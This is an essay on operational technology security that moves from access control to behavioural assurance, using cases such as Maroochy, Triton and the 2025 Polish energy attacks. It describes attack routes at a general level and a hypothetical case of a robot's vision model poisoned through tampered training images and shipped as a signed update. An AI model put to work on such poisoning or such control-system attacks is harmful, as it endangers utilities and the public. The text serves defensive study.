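# From Keeping Intruders Out to Assuring Intended Behaviour in Operational Technology Security

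## What is OT security, and how does it work today?

Operational technology (OT) is computing that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes. It runs power grids, waterworks, refineries, railways and assembly lines. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also includes heating controls and door-entry systems because they sense or change something physical. OT security protects such systems against interference from hostile governments, criminals, disgruntled employees and honest mistakes.

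Most of this protection is access-based security, which controls which people, devices and messages may reach or change a system. Behavioural assurance is a wider goal. It means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system keeps to what the people responsible for it have specified and authorised, even during an attack. The case for this wider goal depends on what the equipment does and how its owners defend it now.

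### The control loop and the equipment around it

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. In a tank that supplies water to a small town, for example, water enters through a motorised inlet valve and leaves through the mains. This flow is the process. The operators want the level at 4 metres, which is called the set point. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading, say 3.6 metres, to a controller. The controller subtracts the reading from the set point, applies a control algorithm to the difference and sends a command to an actuator, here the motor on the valve. The valve opens, the water rises, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

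In the simplest algorithm, the valve opening equals the error multiplied by a fixed gain. With a gain of 100 percent per metre, an error of 0.4 metres opens the valve 40 percent, and at 3.8 metres the opening shrinks to 20 percent. Because the town keeps drawing water, the level settles somewhat below 4 metres, where inflow matches demand. Engineers close the gap with an integral term, which accumulates the error over time, and often add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. With both terms, the method is called proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. All these versions rely on the sensor reading alone, so if the sensor reports 3.6 metres when the tank is full, the controller opens the valve as programmed.

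At a real waterworks, the controller would probably be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cyber security of OT networks* that a PLC reads its inputs, runs its logic and updates its outputs in cycles lasting milliseconds. Engineers write that logic on a separate workstation and load it onto the PLC, usually over a network.

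A utility has many tanks and no operator beside each one, so a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from the distant sites at a control centre. Operators watch them on a screen, called the human-machine interface, and send back new set points, while a database called a historian stores the readings. Stouffer and colleagues give 5 and 60 seconds as examples of a control centre's polling interval for field devices, so the PLC has to handle faster control locally. Refineries and chemical plants, whose equipment is on one site, more often use a distributed control system, in which a supervisory controller coordinates many local ones.

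Hazardous processes have a further layer of protection called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and final elements, such as valves, and its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. A safe state is one in which the system can remain without causing unacceptable harm. Safety instrumented systems are typical of chemical, refinery and nuclear plants. A plain water tank would seldom warrant one, but it makes a simple example. In a tank that overflows at 5 metres, a separate float switch at 4.7 metres would shut a second inlet valve, whatever the PLC is doing. Engineers traditionally kept such systems physically apart from the ordinary controls so that a failure in the control loop could not disable the protection. Stouffer and colleagues note that some newer designs let the two communicate, and that a few combine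 them in one device.

The float switch and its valve provide functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A thick tank wall also protects people, but it is not part of functional safety because it does not respond to inputs. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a claim about a system is true. An operator who has never seen the tank overflow has some reason to trust the float switch, but gains assurance by lifting the float every year, checking that the valve closes and recording the result, at least for the faults this test can reveal.

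### Why safety and availability come before secrecy

Security staff in an office network worry first about the confidentiality and integrity of data. In OT, according to Stouffer and colleagues, safety is the overriding priority, and integrity and availability typically come before confidentiality. They consider any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. A stranger learns very little from the tank's water level, but losing control of the valve for an hour can leave the town dry or flood the pump room.

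This ordering rules out practices that are harmless elsewhere. Operators of a continuous process often cannot reboot a misbehaving server the way office staff can. Locking a login screen after three wrong passwords is sensible on a laptop but dangerous on a console that an operator needs to stop a pump. Encryption adds delay that some control loops cannot tolerate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, co-sealed by agencies from eight other countries, notes the risk of running even a backup over a nearly saturated network that also carries time-critical safety messages.

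Confidentiality still matters because a plant's wiring diagrams, control logic and device addresses may stay unchanged for twenty years or more, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an intruder who has them can build and test malware for that plant. The agency says managers face a harder problem after a break-in if safety depends on software. They must decide whether to send staff to a site that the intruder was able to alter, with no timely, large-scale way to verify that the system is safe again.

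The same priorities slow down patching, the repair of known software flaws. The vendor and the plant owner both have to test a patch first, because a change to the operating system can break the control application that runs on it. Installation usually requires an outage, which the owner must schedule days or weeks ahead, and some equipment then needs revalidation. Often no patch exists. Stouffer and colleagues estimate that OT components last 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for ordinary IT. Vardhan and colleagues give a range of 15 to 25 years for PLCs and similar controllers, well past the end of vendor support. An owner who cannot repair a device can at least restrict who reaches it, for instance by installing a small protective appliance on the cable in front of it.

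Restricting access is especially important because many controllers cannot verify who sent a command. Modbus, a simple and very common industrial messaging protocol, has no built-in authentication or encryption. Vardhan and colleagues find that EtherNet/IP, Profinet and the basic form of DNP3, a protocol common in electric and water utilities, also lack both. If the tank's PLC receives its set points over Modbus, it will accept a well-formed command to fill to 6 metres from anyone who can send it one.

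### How owners control access

For decades, the main defence was isolation. Plants ran on proprietary equipment with no outside connection, an arrangement known as an air gap. Then owners wanted production data in the head office, vendors wanted to maintain equipment remotely, and cheap standard networking replaced proprietary systems. True air gaps became rarer, and owners turned to segmentation, which divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them.

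Segmentation usually follows the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's computing into levels by distance from the physical process. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, Level 1 the controllers, Level 2 the operator screens and local supervision, and Level 3 the systems that serve the whole site, such as the historian. Levels 4 and 5 hold the business systems, including email, accounts and the internet connection. Owners commonly place a demilitarised zone between Levels 3 and 4, a buffer network through which the two sides exchange data without connecting directly.

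Stouffer and colleagues advise owners to set their firewalls so that only adjacent levels can connect. A clerk at Level 4 can then read yesterday's tank levels from a copy in the buffer network, but the firewalls block any message from the clerk's computer to the PLC. They also recommend making the rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic, though practice varies a good deal. For stronger separation, an owner can install a data diode, which passes data in only one direction. Placed between Levels 2 and 3, it protects the lower levels from threats at higher levels, but it also blocks legitimate commands from above.

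If staff manage the firewall between the office and OT networks from the office side, an intruder who captures a privileged office account can open it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore advises against administering a more critical network from a less critical one. It also recommends segmenting an organisation's OT from other companies' OT. For example, an electricity transmission operator may connect to a 2-gigawatt power station and a 5-megawatt solar farm. The power station matters far more to engineers concerned with reliability, but the two connections are equally critical as ways in for an attacker.

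Remote access deliberately opens a path through all these layers, usually so that a vendor can diagnose a fault. Stouffer and colleagues recommend granting it only for a justified need. Their recommended safeguards include encrypted connections, a second proof of identity besides the password, sessions that start from the OT side, timers that withdraw access automatically, and labels on the connection hardware so that operators can unplug it quickly. They also recommend keeping the key switch found on many PLCs and safety controllers in the "Run" position except while an engineer is actively programming the device.

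Some IT departments have moved towards zero trust, in which a system checks each request close to the resource, keeps re-checking, and grants no privilege for being inside the network. This works poorly on the plant floor, where many PLCs do not support the technology and operators often share login credentials. Stouffer and colleagues therefore suggest applying it at Level 3 and above, which leaves the devices that move the valves behind the older kind of boundary.

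### IEC 62443

The main international standard for OT security is IEC 62443, a series of documents that began with a committee the International Society of Automation (ISA) formed in 2002. ISA now develops the series with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the technical content is identical in both organisations' versions, according to ISA's *Quick Start Guide*. Some parts cover general concepts and terms, and others are for each of the parties who share responsibility for a plant.

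| Part | Concerns | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 (2024) | Asset owners | Security programme for a plant in operation |
| 2-4 (2023) | Service providers | Capabilities of the firms that integrate and maintain systems, such as patching, backup and remote access |
| 3-2 (2020) | System design | Risk assessment, zones and conduits, target security levels |
| 3-3 (2013) | Systems | Technical security requirements for a whole control system |
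| 4-1 (2018) | Product suppliers | Secure development process |
| 4-2 (2019) | Components | Technical security requirements for individual products |

Part 3-2 sets out a procedure for segmentation. The owner first defines the system under consideration and makes an initial risk assessment, then divides the system into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with common security requirements, and a conduit is a controlled communication path between zones. At the waterworks, the PLC and its operator screen might form one zone, the float switch and its logic another, and the vendor's remote connection a third. If the initial risk is more than the owner will tolerate, the owner assesses each zone and conduit in detail. IEC describes the outcome as a target security level for each zone and conduit, based on threat and risk. The owner then documents and approves the requirements.

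The requirements themselves fall under seven headings, which the series calls foundational requirements and which LMU (2026) lists in a set of notes on OT security:

1. Identification and authentication control: establishing who or what is connecting.
2. Use control: limiting what an identified user may do, so that an operator can change a set point but cannot rewrite the PLC's logic.
3. System integrity: protecting software, messages and data from unauthorised change.
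4. Data confidentiality: keeping information from people with no right to it.
5. Restricted data flow: dividing the network and controlling what crosses the boundaries.
6. Timely response to events: logging and reporting violations soon enough for somebody to act.
7. Resource availability: keeping essential functions running during an attack or a failure.

Part 3-3 breaks these headings into detailed requirements for a whole control system, and Part 4-2 does the same for components. How much of a requirement applies depends on the security level, which the series grades by the attacker's means. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse. Level 2 assumes a deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and little motivation. At Level 3 the attacker has sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control, and at Level 4 the attacker also has extensive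 resources and high motivation. *IEC 62443 Standard*, a page in a manual from the equipment vendor Schneider Electric, associates Level 2 with a lone hacker, Level 3 with a hacktivist or terrorist, and Level 4 with a nation state, but these labels are shorthand and real groups do not fit them so neatly.

Each level comes in three versions. The target level is what the risk assessment calls for, the capability level is the most that a product or system can provide, and the achieved level is what the installation actually provides. The achieved level should be at least as high as the target; where it falls short, LMU prescribes compensating measures or an upgrade. A PLC capable of Level 3 may sit in a zone that achieves only Level 1 because nobody changed the default password. In the series, the levels are also meant for individual requirements, so a single number for a whole product is misleading.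 Even when an owner uses them correctly, the levels grade resistance to an attacker of a given strength, not how much damage an attacker can do after getting through.

### The NIST guide and its current revision

Suppliers can certify products against the IEC 62443 standard, whereas NIST's guide, Special Publication 800-82, is free advice that organisations outside the US government use voluntarily. NIST warns against treating it as a checklist. Much of the guide explains plant equipment to IT staff and security to control engineers. Its most practical addition is an "overlay" that adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large general catalogue of security controls, to OT, with separate baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. For individual controls, Stouffer and colleagues also explain why one may not suit a given plant and what the owner might do instead.

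Revision 3, published in September 2023, was still the current edition in May 2026. It replaced the 2015 revision and widened the scope from industrial control systems to OT as a whole. NIST began work on a fourth revision on 22 January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which invited suggestions but included no draft text. The proposals include a separate document for the overlay and new or expanded guidance on digital twins, artificial intelligence and behavioural anomaly detection, which looks for unusual activity in a system that an intruder may already have entered.

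## Why is keeping intruders out not enough?

Access-based security does not check whether a permitted command is safe at that moment, or whether the reading a controller acts on is true. For example, an engineer with a valid account can set the water tank's target level to 6 metres even though the tank overflows at 5, and the PLC will open the valve.

Attackers have exploited this gap since at least 2000. Better access controls would have stopped some of them, and some cases are stronger evidence than others.

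### Harmful commands from a trusted source

The first widely known attack on a control system was on the sewer system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. Abrams and Weiss reconstruct it, largely from court records, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. The system had 142 pumping stations, each with a small computer that received commands and sent alarms by radio. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation for the contractor, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999. The council turned him down for a job a month later. He then drove around the district with one of the contractor's station computers, a two-way radio and a laptop running the contractor's configuration software, sending commands and false data under the addresses of real pumping stations.

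The radio network could not tell the intruder's computer from a genuine station. Pumps did not run when they should have, and alarms never reached the central computer. Staff blamed the installation and reloaded all the software, but the pump settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced by itself. An investigator from the contractor logged the radio traffic and traced the bad messages to station 14. He went there, found it working properly and renumbered it as station 3, so any further message from "station 14" had to be false. The intruder then switched to another number. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the worst result to 26 March 2000, when 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed.

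The well-known Maroochy attack is weaker evidence against access controls than it may appear, because the council had none. Abrams and Weiss think device authentication and restrictions on wireless access could have prevented or reduced the damage, though they add that somebody with Boden's knowledge might have defeated them. A few months earlier, when he was site supervisor, he would have had most of the permissions he needed. The first clue was that working equipment was doing things nobody had told it to do, and it would have been the same if he had attacked then.

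In a recent campaign in the United States, intruders altered the controllers' own programs. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other agencies, describes how they reached PLCs through the open internet and connected with the manufacturers' programming software. At one site they loaded an altered project file, the package that holds a PLC's logic and settings, and the PLC accepted it as it would a new program from an engineer. The file kept the logic that ran the downstream equipment but added instructions that overrode the safe operating limits. The advisory also reports changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without any warning to the operators.

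These intruders got in because owners had left controllers exposed and misconfigured, which is an ordinary access failure. A key switch in the "Run" position would have blocked the new program. But if an owner turns the key after the program has been altered, the switch protects the altered program. A later FBI alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), therefore tells owners to review the project file before they turn the key. The switch is useful only if the owner has some way to establish that the controller is running the right program.

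### Intruders already inside

An intruder who controls a machine behind a firewall can send commands from an address that neighbouring equipment already trusts.

Vardhan and colleagues report that the intrusions in Ukraine began when attackers sent dispatch staff at electricity distributors Word documents with malicious macros. The attackers then spent months in the networks before the blackout of December 2015. They used stolen staff credentials, so the access controls recorded valid logins. They then cut customers' power by opening circuit breakers with the distributors' own control software. A year later, malware called Industroyer tripped breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. It issued commands directly in the industrial protocols that the substation equipment used, without going through an operator's console.

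In 2017, the Triton malware reached the safety instrumented system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The safety controllers shut the plant down, apparently because of a mistake in the intruders' code, and the shutdown led to the intruders' discovery. Without that mistake, the plant could have kept running while the intruders controlled its last automatic protection.

The best recent record comes from Poland, where attackers struck several energy sites on 29 December 2025. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by the national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, covers a combined heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. The intruder entered the plant's network on or soon after 18 December and tried to log in to its firewall, then tried again three days later. Both attempts failed, but this made little difference because the intruder was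 already behind the firewall and could scan the network from there. On 25 December the intruder connected to three Siemens PLCs. On 29 December, from about 5:30 a.m., the intruder put the PLCs into STOP mode and set passwords on them, and the steam turbine and water treatment system shut down.

Maintenance work was under way that day, so the plant's staff assumed a contractor had made an error, and they reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the other attacks. Operators had meanwhile restored the PLCs by resetting them and loading backups of their logic. Customers did not lose heat or electricity, but the resets erased the controllers' logs.

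### Connections the system cannot do without

The intruder had reached the plant through a network that its users thought was isolated. Many energy sites communicate with the regional grid operator over a private APN, a closed section of a mobile phone network, separate from the public internet. CERT Polska traced the path back from the damaged PLCs and found that the intruder had first taken over an internet-facing firewall at a wind farm, and from there a cellular router with a SIM card for the private APN. Any device on that network could contact any other, including a controller at the heat and power plant with its administration page open and its factory password unchanged.

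The grid operator had required all traffic between its network and the wind farm's controller to pass over a serial link, and the installation complied. Nobody had set a rule for the router's administration page. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route, but it found that the permissive configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. Nine days before it published these findings on 8 August 2026, the FBI alert had listed private APNs among the isolated arrangements that water utilities should consider. That advice is still reasonable for a utility whose PLC is on the open internet, provided the utility also blocks devices on the private network from contacting one another. CERT Polska advises owners who cannot verify how a private APN is set up to trust it no more than the internet.

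Cutting the connection altogether is rarely possible. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which covers the other attacks of the same day, the substations that link wind and solar farms to the Polish grid are usually unstaffed, and the grid operator supervises them from a distance. The attackers wrecked control equipment at 30 or more of these sites. Electricity generation continued, but the grid operators lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely. Disconnecting such a substation for security would also leave the grid operator unable to supervise or control it remotely.

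People can still carry files across a true air gap. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, crossed the gap on USB drives, so a firewall had no outside traffic to inspect. Vardhan and colleagues point out that Stuxnet ran as soon as Windows displayed the icon of an infected file, so disabling the feature that starts programs automatically would not have helped.

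VicOne's *How Physical AI Challenges Traditional Security Assumptions for Autonomous Systems* extends the argument to robots. VicOne sells security products for robots, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It says many robots depend on outside connections for fleet management, diagnostics and software updates, but accepts that some can work with few or none. Its stronger point is that an air gap cannot separate a robot from the people and objects around it, which also influence what it does.

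### Approved updates that carry the harm

Security staff want a connection for software updates because updates deliver fixes, but that connection also gives whoever controls the source a route into every customer's systems. Vardhan and colleagues cite two attacks on widely used IT management software, SolarWinds Orion in 2020 and Kaseya VSA in 2021, in which trusted update channels delivered the attackers' code. The Kaseya attack spread through firms that manage their clients' computers, and it reached clients that operate OT.

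The usual safeguard is a digital signature, which lets a device verify who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. In the Polish attacks, the attackers uploaded corrupted firmware (a device's built-in software) to Hitachi controllers at most of the affected wind and solar sites, and the controllers then restarted endlessly. CERT Polska found that some of the controllers could have checked the firmware's signature, but none had the check turned on, and a known flaw would have let an attacker bypass it. If the check had been turned on and free of that flaw, it would have rejected the corrupted firmware, but it would still have accepted a harmful file that the manufacturer had signed.

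VicOne describes a hypothetical case of this kind, in which a company runs robots that inspect metal brackets by camera at several customers' factories. The company retrains the vision model every week on recent production images and sends the new version to all the robots. Somebody tampers with the images at a supplier so that brackets with hairline cracks are labelled "sound". The training software runs normally, and the company signs the resulting model and sends it out.

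| Control | What it establishes | Result for the manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The company released the file and nobody has changed it since | Passes, because the company signed it after the tampering |
| Encryption | Nobody read or changed the file on its way | Passes |
| Authentication and authorisation | The update server is genuine and may install models | Passes |
| Zones and conduits | The traffic follows an approved path | Passes, because updates have an approved path |
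| Malware scan | The file contains no known malicious code | Passes, because only the model's numerical values have changed |
| Security patches | The robot's software has no known unrepaired flaw | Passes |

Suppose a robot inspects 2,000 brackets a day, of which 20 have cracks. The old model caught 19 of them and the new one catches 5. A supervisor who tracks daily rejections for cracks would notice the drop within a day or two, but it would look much the same if the foundry had started making better brackets. Re-inspecting a sample by hand would settle the matter, but slowly. If a person checks 40 of the accepted brackets each day, and the robot never rejects a sound one, the person will find a missed crack about every three days, compared with about every 50 days under the old model.

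A quicker test is to keep a set of 100 cracked brackets and show them to each new model before it goes to customers. The old model would catch about 95 and the manipulated one about 25, and the foundry's quality doesn't affect the result. Someone who expected this test could tamper only with images of one unusual type of bracket. The overall score would then hardly change, and the test would reveal the fault only if the set included brackets of that type.

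Stricter access control at the supplier that held the images could still have helped, but the factory that relies on the robot has no authority over that supplier and may not know about it. The factory's own controls start only when the model arrives, and by then the damage is inside a properly signed file.

### False readings at the sensor

Access controls have even less to inspect when the false signal is physical. Suppose the town's water tank has an ultrasonic level sensor, which times an echo from the water's surface. If a loose board lodges under the sensor, the echo returns early and the reading stays at 4.2 metres. Because that is above the set point, the PLC keeps the inlet valve shut. If the tank's floor area is 100 square metres and the town draws 50 cubic metres an hour, the real level falls by half a metre an hour, and a tank that started at 4 metres is empty in eight hours.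 Nobody has logged in or sent a message, and the control loop responds the same way whether the wind or a saboteur put the board there.

Documented attacks on plants only partly support this worry. Boden sent false data by radio, the FBI reports that intruders in the recent American campaign manipulated the figures on operators' screens, and Stuxnet played back recorded normal readings while the centrifuges failed. In each case the attacker falsified data after the measurement, and access controls on the network or the computers might have prevented it. VicOne lists a manipulated sensor signal among its scenarios but names no real incident. Such an attack is possible because of how control loops work, but for now it deserves less weight than the failures that have already stopped pumps and turbines.

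Godse, who heads the Data Security Council of India, writes that an attacker who can change what a control room displays leaves operators unable to trust their instruments. The operators need a second source to check the display against, such as a flow meter on a town's water main.

### Harm before anyone can respond

Owners can tolerate some intrusions if people have time to notice and intervene, and that time depends on the process. At Maroochy, people had weeks, which was not enough. In Idaho National Laboratory's timeline, the faults began in late January 2000 and engineers confirmed human interference on 16 March, ten days before the overflow. By then the council was sending workers to run the pumps by hand, but they could not keep up. The number of faults did not return to normal until October, months after Boden's arrest.

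At the Polish heat and power plant, recovery began about half an hour after the process stopped, but the intruder stayed in the network for more than two and a half hours after that. Some of the damage was automated. At the wind and solar sites, the attackers' tools worked through the devices in order of network address, faster than a person could have followed. For robots, VicOne estimates that a physical action follows a compromise within milliseconds to seconds. This is a vendor's estimate for three of its own scenarios, though it is plausible for any machine that acts on each new camera image.

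A faster defence can rely on what software does rather than on who started it. At a larger Polish heat and power plant, which supplies almost half a million customers, the attackers had held privileged accounts since earlier in 2025. They used the organisation's own administrative tools to distribute software that destroys data. CERT Polska reports that this software was blocked by endpoint detection software, which watches programs on each computer for malicious activity. The accounts were authorised to distribute software, but the protection still worked because it acted on the software's behaviour. However, it protected only computers and data, and would not have detected a command that was dangerous only to a turbine.

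### The case for basic defences first

Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, sees much less need for a new approach. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, he says that a company following IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI", meaning AI built into control software. He reasons that zones and conduits permit only communication the owner has explicitly allowed, so any attempt by an AI component to contact something outside its zone will fail.

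This protects well against several real dangers, including leaks of plant data to an outside AI service and remote control of the AI by a stranger. It does not cover harm that stays within the permitted paths. An AI component that controls the town's inlet valve can overflow the tank without sending a message outside its zone, and the manipulated inspection model arrives through a conduit the owner approved. Other parts of IEC 62443, such as the requirements for secure development, would reduce the chance of a bad model leaving the supplier, but Reynolds does not base his argument on them.

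A 2025 IBM study cited in the same article seems to support him. Of the organisations surveyed, 13 percent reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97 percent of those lacked proper access controls for AI. However, the breaches happened in business systems, and the 97 percent figure covers only organisations that had a breach. If nearly all the others also lacked the controls, the figure can't be used to judge how well access controls prevent breaches. Another contributor to the article, Lauren Blocker of the equipment maker Rockwell Automation, recommends watching for unexpected changes to configurations and process variables, even when they are made through authenticated accounts.

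A second version of the objection is about priorities. After an attack on more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at the OT security firm Dragos, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that recent attackers had picked small utilities whose controllers were on the internet with default passwords, which he called "very low-hanging fruit". Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported at the time that the state had not identified the attackers. The FBI alert covers water utilities in at least seven states where intruders changed the network addresses and passwords of exposed PLCs, and some of those utilities lost pressure or had flooding. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the FBI did not link its cases to Minnesota, so the two counts may overlap. The US cybersecurity agency CISA advised owners to take PLCs off the internet, change default passwords, accept remote access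 only from known machines and keep a clean backup.

The Polish evidence supports the same conclusion. At every affected wind and solar site, staff could log in to the internet-facing firewall remotely without a second proof of identity, and the attackers used factory passwords on several makes of equipment. At some sites the operators' computers had a different administrator password, which the attackers failed to guess, and those computers survived.

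Surveys of how OT intrusions begin also support a focus on basic defences. Vardhan and colleagues find that most documented intrusions start in the office network and move inward. They call phishing the most common way in, but also report that exploited flaws in remote-access equipment dominated the incidents Dragos catalogued in 2023 and 2024. These two claims are hard to reconcile unless they cover different periods or sets of incidents, but both describe ordinary break-ins that basic defences address.

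An owner whose PLC still accepts connections from anyone on the internet should therefore fix that before buying tools to monitor behaviour. The fix costs little and would have prevented much of the damage in the recent American and Polish attacks. But figures on how intrusions begin are biased towards this conclusion, because they count only events that somebody recognised as intrusions. A poisoned model or a falsified reading looks like a defect, and the stopped turbine in Poland was nearly recorded as a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska advises owners to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

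Basic security measures may also delay attackers less than they used to. Godse argues that attackers' main obstacle was usually a lack of engineers who understood what a given command would do to a process, rather than the break-in itself. He expects AI models that can read plant diagrams and control logic to supply some of that knowledge. His article is an opinion piece and cites no incident as evidence. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, claims that attackers already use AI to find and target industrial controllers. It recommends strengthening both baseline security and the ability to operate through disruption.

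Official lists of basic measures already include checks on behaviour. In its alert, the FBI tells water utilities to compare the program running on each PLC with a known good copy, to inspect backups for malicious logic before restoring them, and to practise running the plant by hand. At least one utility discovered altered project files because its staff noticed that the control logic at several sites no longer matched.

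## What does it mean to secure a system's behaviour?

Comparing a PLC's program with a known good copy shows whether anyone has changed it, but not whether the approved program would stop an engineer from overfilling a town's water tank. Two current definitions of security differ on whether an approved program that allows this is a security problem.

### Two definitions of security

The IEC is preparing a new edition of IEC 62443-1-1, the part of its OT security series that sets out concepts and terms. *IEC TC 65* (Belliardi, 2026), a set of slides by the secretary of the responsible committee, quotes the draft, which defines a control system as secure when it is "free from unauthorized access and from unauthorized or accidental change, destruction or loss". The draft defines cyber security separately, as the actions needed to prevent unauthorised use, denial of service, modification, disclosure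 and damage. It thus treats security as a condition of the system and cyber security as the work of achieving it. The wording may still change before publication.

*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022), published as NIST Special Publication 800-160, Volume 1, Revision 1, is a guide for engineers who build systems of any kind. It defines security as "freedom from those conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences". An asset is anything of value, including people, equipment and the system's ability to do its job. A secure system must deliver its intended behaviour and avoid any unintended behaviour that amounts to a loss. The guide lists authorised use, machine faults and planned events with unforeseen results among the possible causes of loss. Engineers should judge how serious a loss is without considering its cause; a flat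 tyre, for example, strands the driver whether it was caused by a manufacturing defect or a knife.

Applied to the waterworks, the definitions give these results:

| Event | Draft IEC definition | NIST definition |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger reads the tank level and does nothing else | Security failure, because the access was unauthorised | Security failure only if the disclosure could lead to an unacceptable loss |
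| A stranger loads a program without the safe limits | Security failure, because the change was unauthorised | Security failure, because the tank could overflow |
| An engineer with a valid account sets the level to 6 metres | Unclear: the change was authorised and deliberate, although the overflow was not | Security failure, because the tank could overflow |
| A loose board under the level sensor holds the reading at 4.2 metres | Unclear: nobody gained access, and the control system itself is unchanged | Security failure, because the tank could run dry |

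Neither definition contains the other. The IEC draft covers harmless snooping, which may fall outside NIST's definition. Because it includes the word "accidental", it also covers some events with no intruder, such as a technician deleting the wrong file. NIST's definition covers harm through approved channels, but the owner must decide which losses are unacceptable before anyone can apply it.

Ross and colleagues describe the main objective of NIST's approach as ensuring that only intended behaviours and outcomes occur, and they base it on authorisation. They still regard controlled access as essential, because without it an owner has no grounds for claiming that a system is secure. In their account, an ideal secure system delivers what its users need despite attacks and accidents, produces only the desired behaviour while doing so, and allows only authorised interactions. An access policy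 deals directly with the authorised interactions, but whether the system keeps working and behaves as desired depends on what those interactions do to the process.

### How permitted commands combine into harm

In its basic form, an access policy is a table of rules that allows or denies each combination of subject (a person or program), object (such as a valve) and operation (such as "close"). A series of requests complies with the policy if each request complies.

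Suppose the waterworks fills its tank with a centrifugal pump, whose spinning wheel pushes water outwards, and a motorised valve sits between the pump and the tank. The staff have four routine commands: start the pump, stop the pump, open the valve and close the valve. They usually start the pump with the valve closed, which reduces the load on the motor, and open the valve within a minute. If the valve stays closed, the pump churns the same water and heats it. If 20 kilowatts goes into 50 litres of trapped water and little heat escapes, the temperature rises by almost 6 degrees Celsius a minute. Water that starts at 15 degrees reaches 100 in about 15 minutes, and the pump's seals or casing may then fail.

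On a normal day, the staff start the pump, open the valve, stop the pump and close the valve. If they forget to stop the pump, the other three commands leave it running against a closed valve. Any access policy that permits normal work must allow all four commands, so it also allows the three that cause harm. Dividing the commands between an operator who controls the pump and a technician who controls the valve does not help, because either can send a permitted command without knowing what the other has done. The harm also depends on the missing stop command, and an access policy can only allow or deny commands that someone sends.

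An owner could add a rule, called an interlock, that blocks the "close valve" command while the pump is running. This is a sensible precaution, but whether the command is allowed now depends on the state of the equipment as well as on who sent it. The rule also doesn't cover a valve that jams shut, or a pump that somebody starts against a closed valve and forgets. A rule that covers all these cases has to refer to the process over time: the pump must not run for more than 60 seconds without flow.

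### The behavioural goal

A behavioural goal applies to whole courses of events. Stating it precisely takes four sets, which the owner has to choose:

- *A*, the attacks and faults that the system should withstand
- *G*, the acceptable states of the system
- *S*, the safe states
- *L*, the states that count as a loss, none of which belongs to *G* or *S*

Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the system at time *t*. The system meets the goal if, for every attack or fault in *A* and every course of events that could follow, at least one of these conditions holds:

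- *x*(*t*) is in *G* at all times.
- There is a time *T* from which *x*(*t*) remains in *S*, and *x*(*t*) is not in *L* at any time before *T*.

In other words, the system stays within acceptable limits or reaches a safe state before any loss occurs.

For the pump, a loss might be water above 90 degrees in the casing, and a safe state might be a motor without power. The owner assumes an attacker who controls the PLC and the network but cannot tamper with a separate flow switch wired into the motor's power supply. If the switch cuts the power after 60 seconds without flow, the water has warmed by only about 6 degrees. The switch must then stay off until somebody resets it by hand at the pump. Otherwise the attacker could restart the motor every minute, and the water would reach 90 degrees on the fourteenth run, even though each run adds only about 6 degrees and would be acceptable by itself.

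The assumptions in *A* matter as much as the limits. If *A* included every conceivable attack, no system could meet the goal, because an attacker could always cut through a pipe with a saw. Ross and colleagues advise engineers to consider what can happen rather than what is likely to happen. Because money is limited, they also accept less than perfect security. An "adequately secure" system meets a minimum level of security and is as secure as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further improvement would require a disproportionate sacrifice of money, time or performance. People can reasonably disagree about where that point lies, so the owner should state the assumptions openly.

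Choosing a safe state can be just as difficult. With the pump off and the town drawing water as usual, a tank filled to 4 metres empties in eight hours. If an empty tank counts as a loss, switching off the pump only gives the staff eight hours to restore pumping or find other water. A permanently switched-off system could satisfy a carelessly written goal, so the goal has to include the required service. Ross and colleagues allow for systems that must keep running in a less than fully secure state because stopping would be worse.

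### Authorised by whom, and intended by whom?

Authorisation is permission for somebody to do something, while intention concerns what the system is for. An action can be authorised without being intended, and vice versa. For example, an engineer who means to type 4 metres but types 6 has given an authorised command with an unintended result. An operator who borrows a colleague's login to stop an overheating pump has done something unauthorised that the owner would probably want.

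Ross and colleagues divide intention into design intent, which is what the design should achieve, and user intent, which is what the user expects. They require a system to satisfy both. A car departs from its design intent if its steering fails, and from the driver's intent if an attacker takes over the steering.

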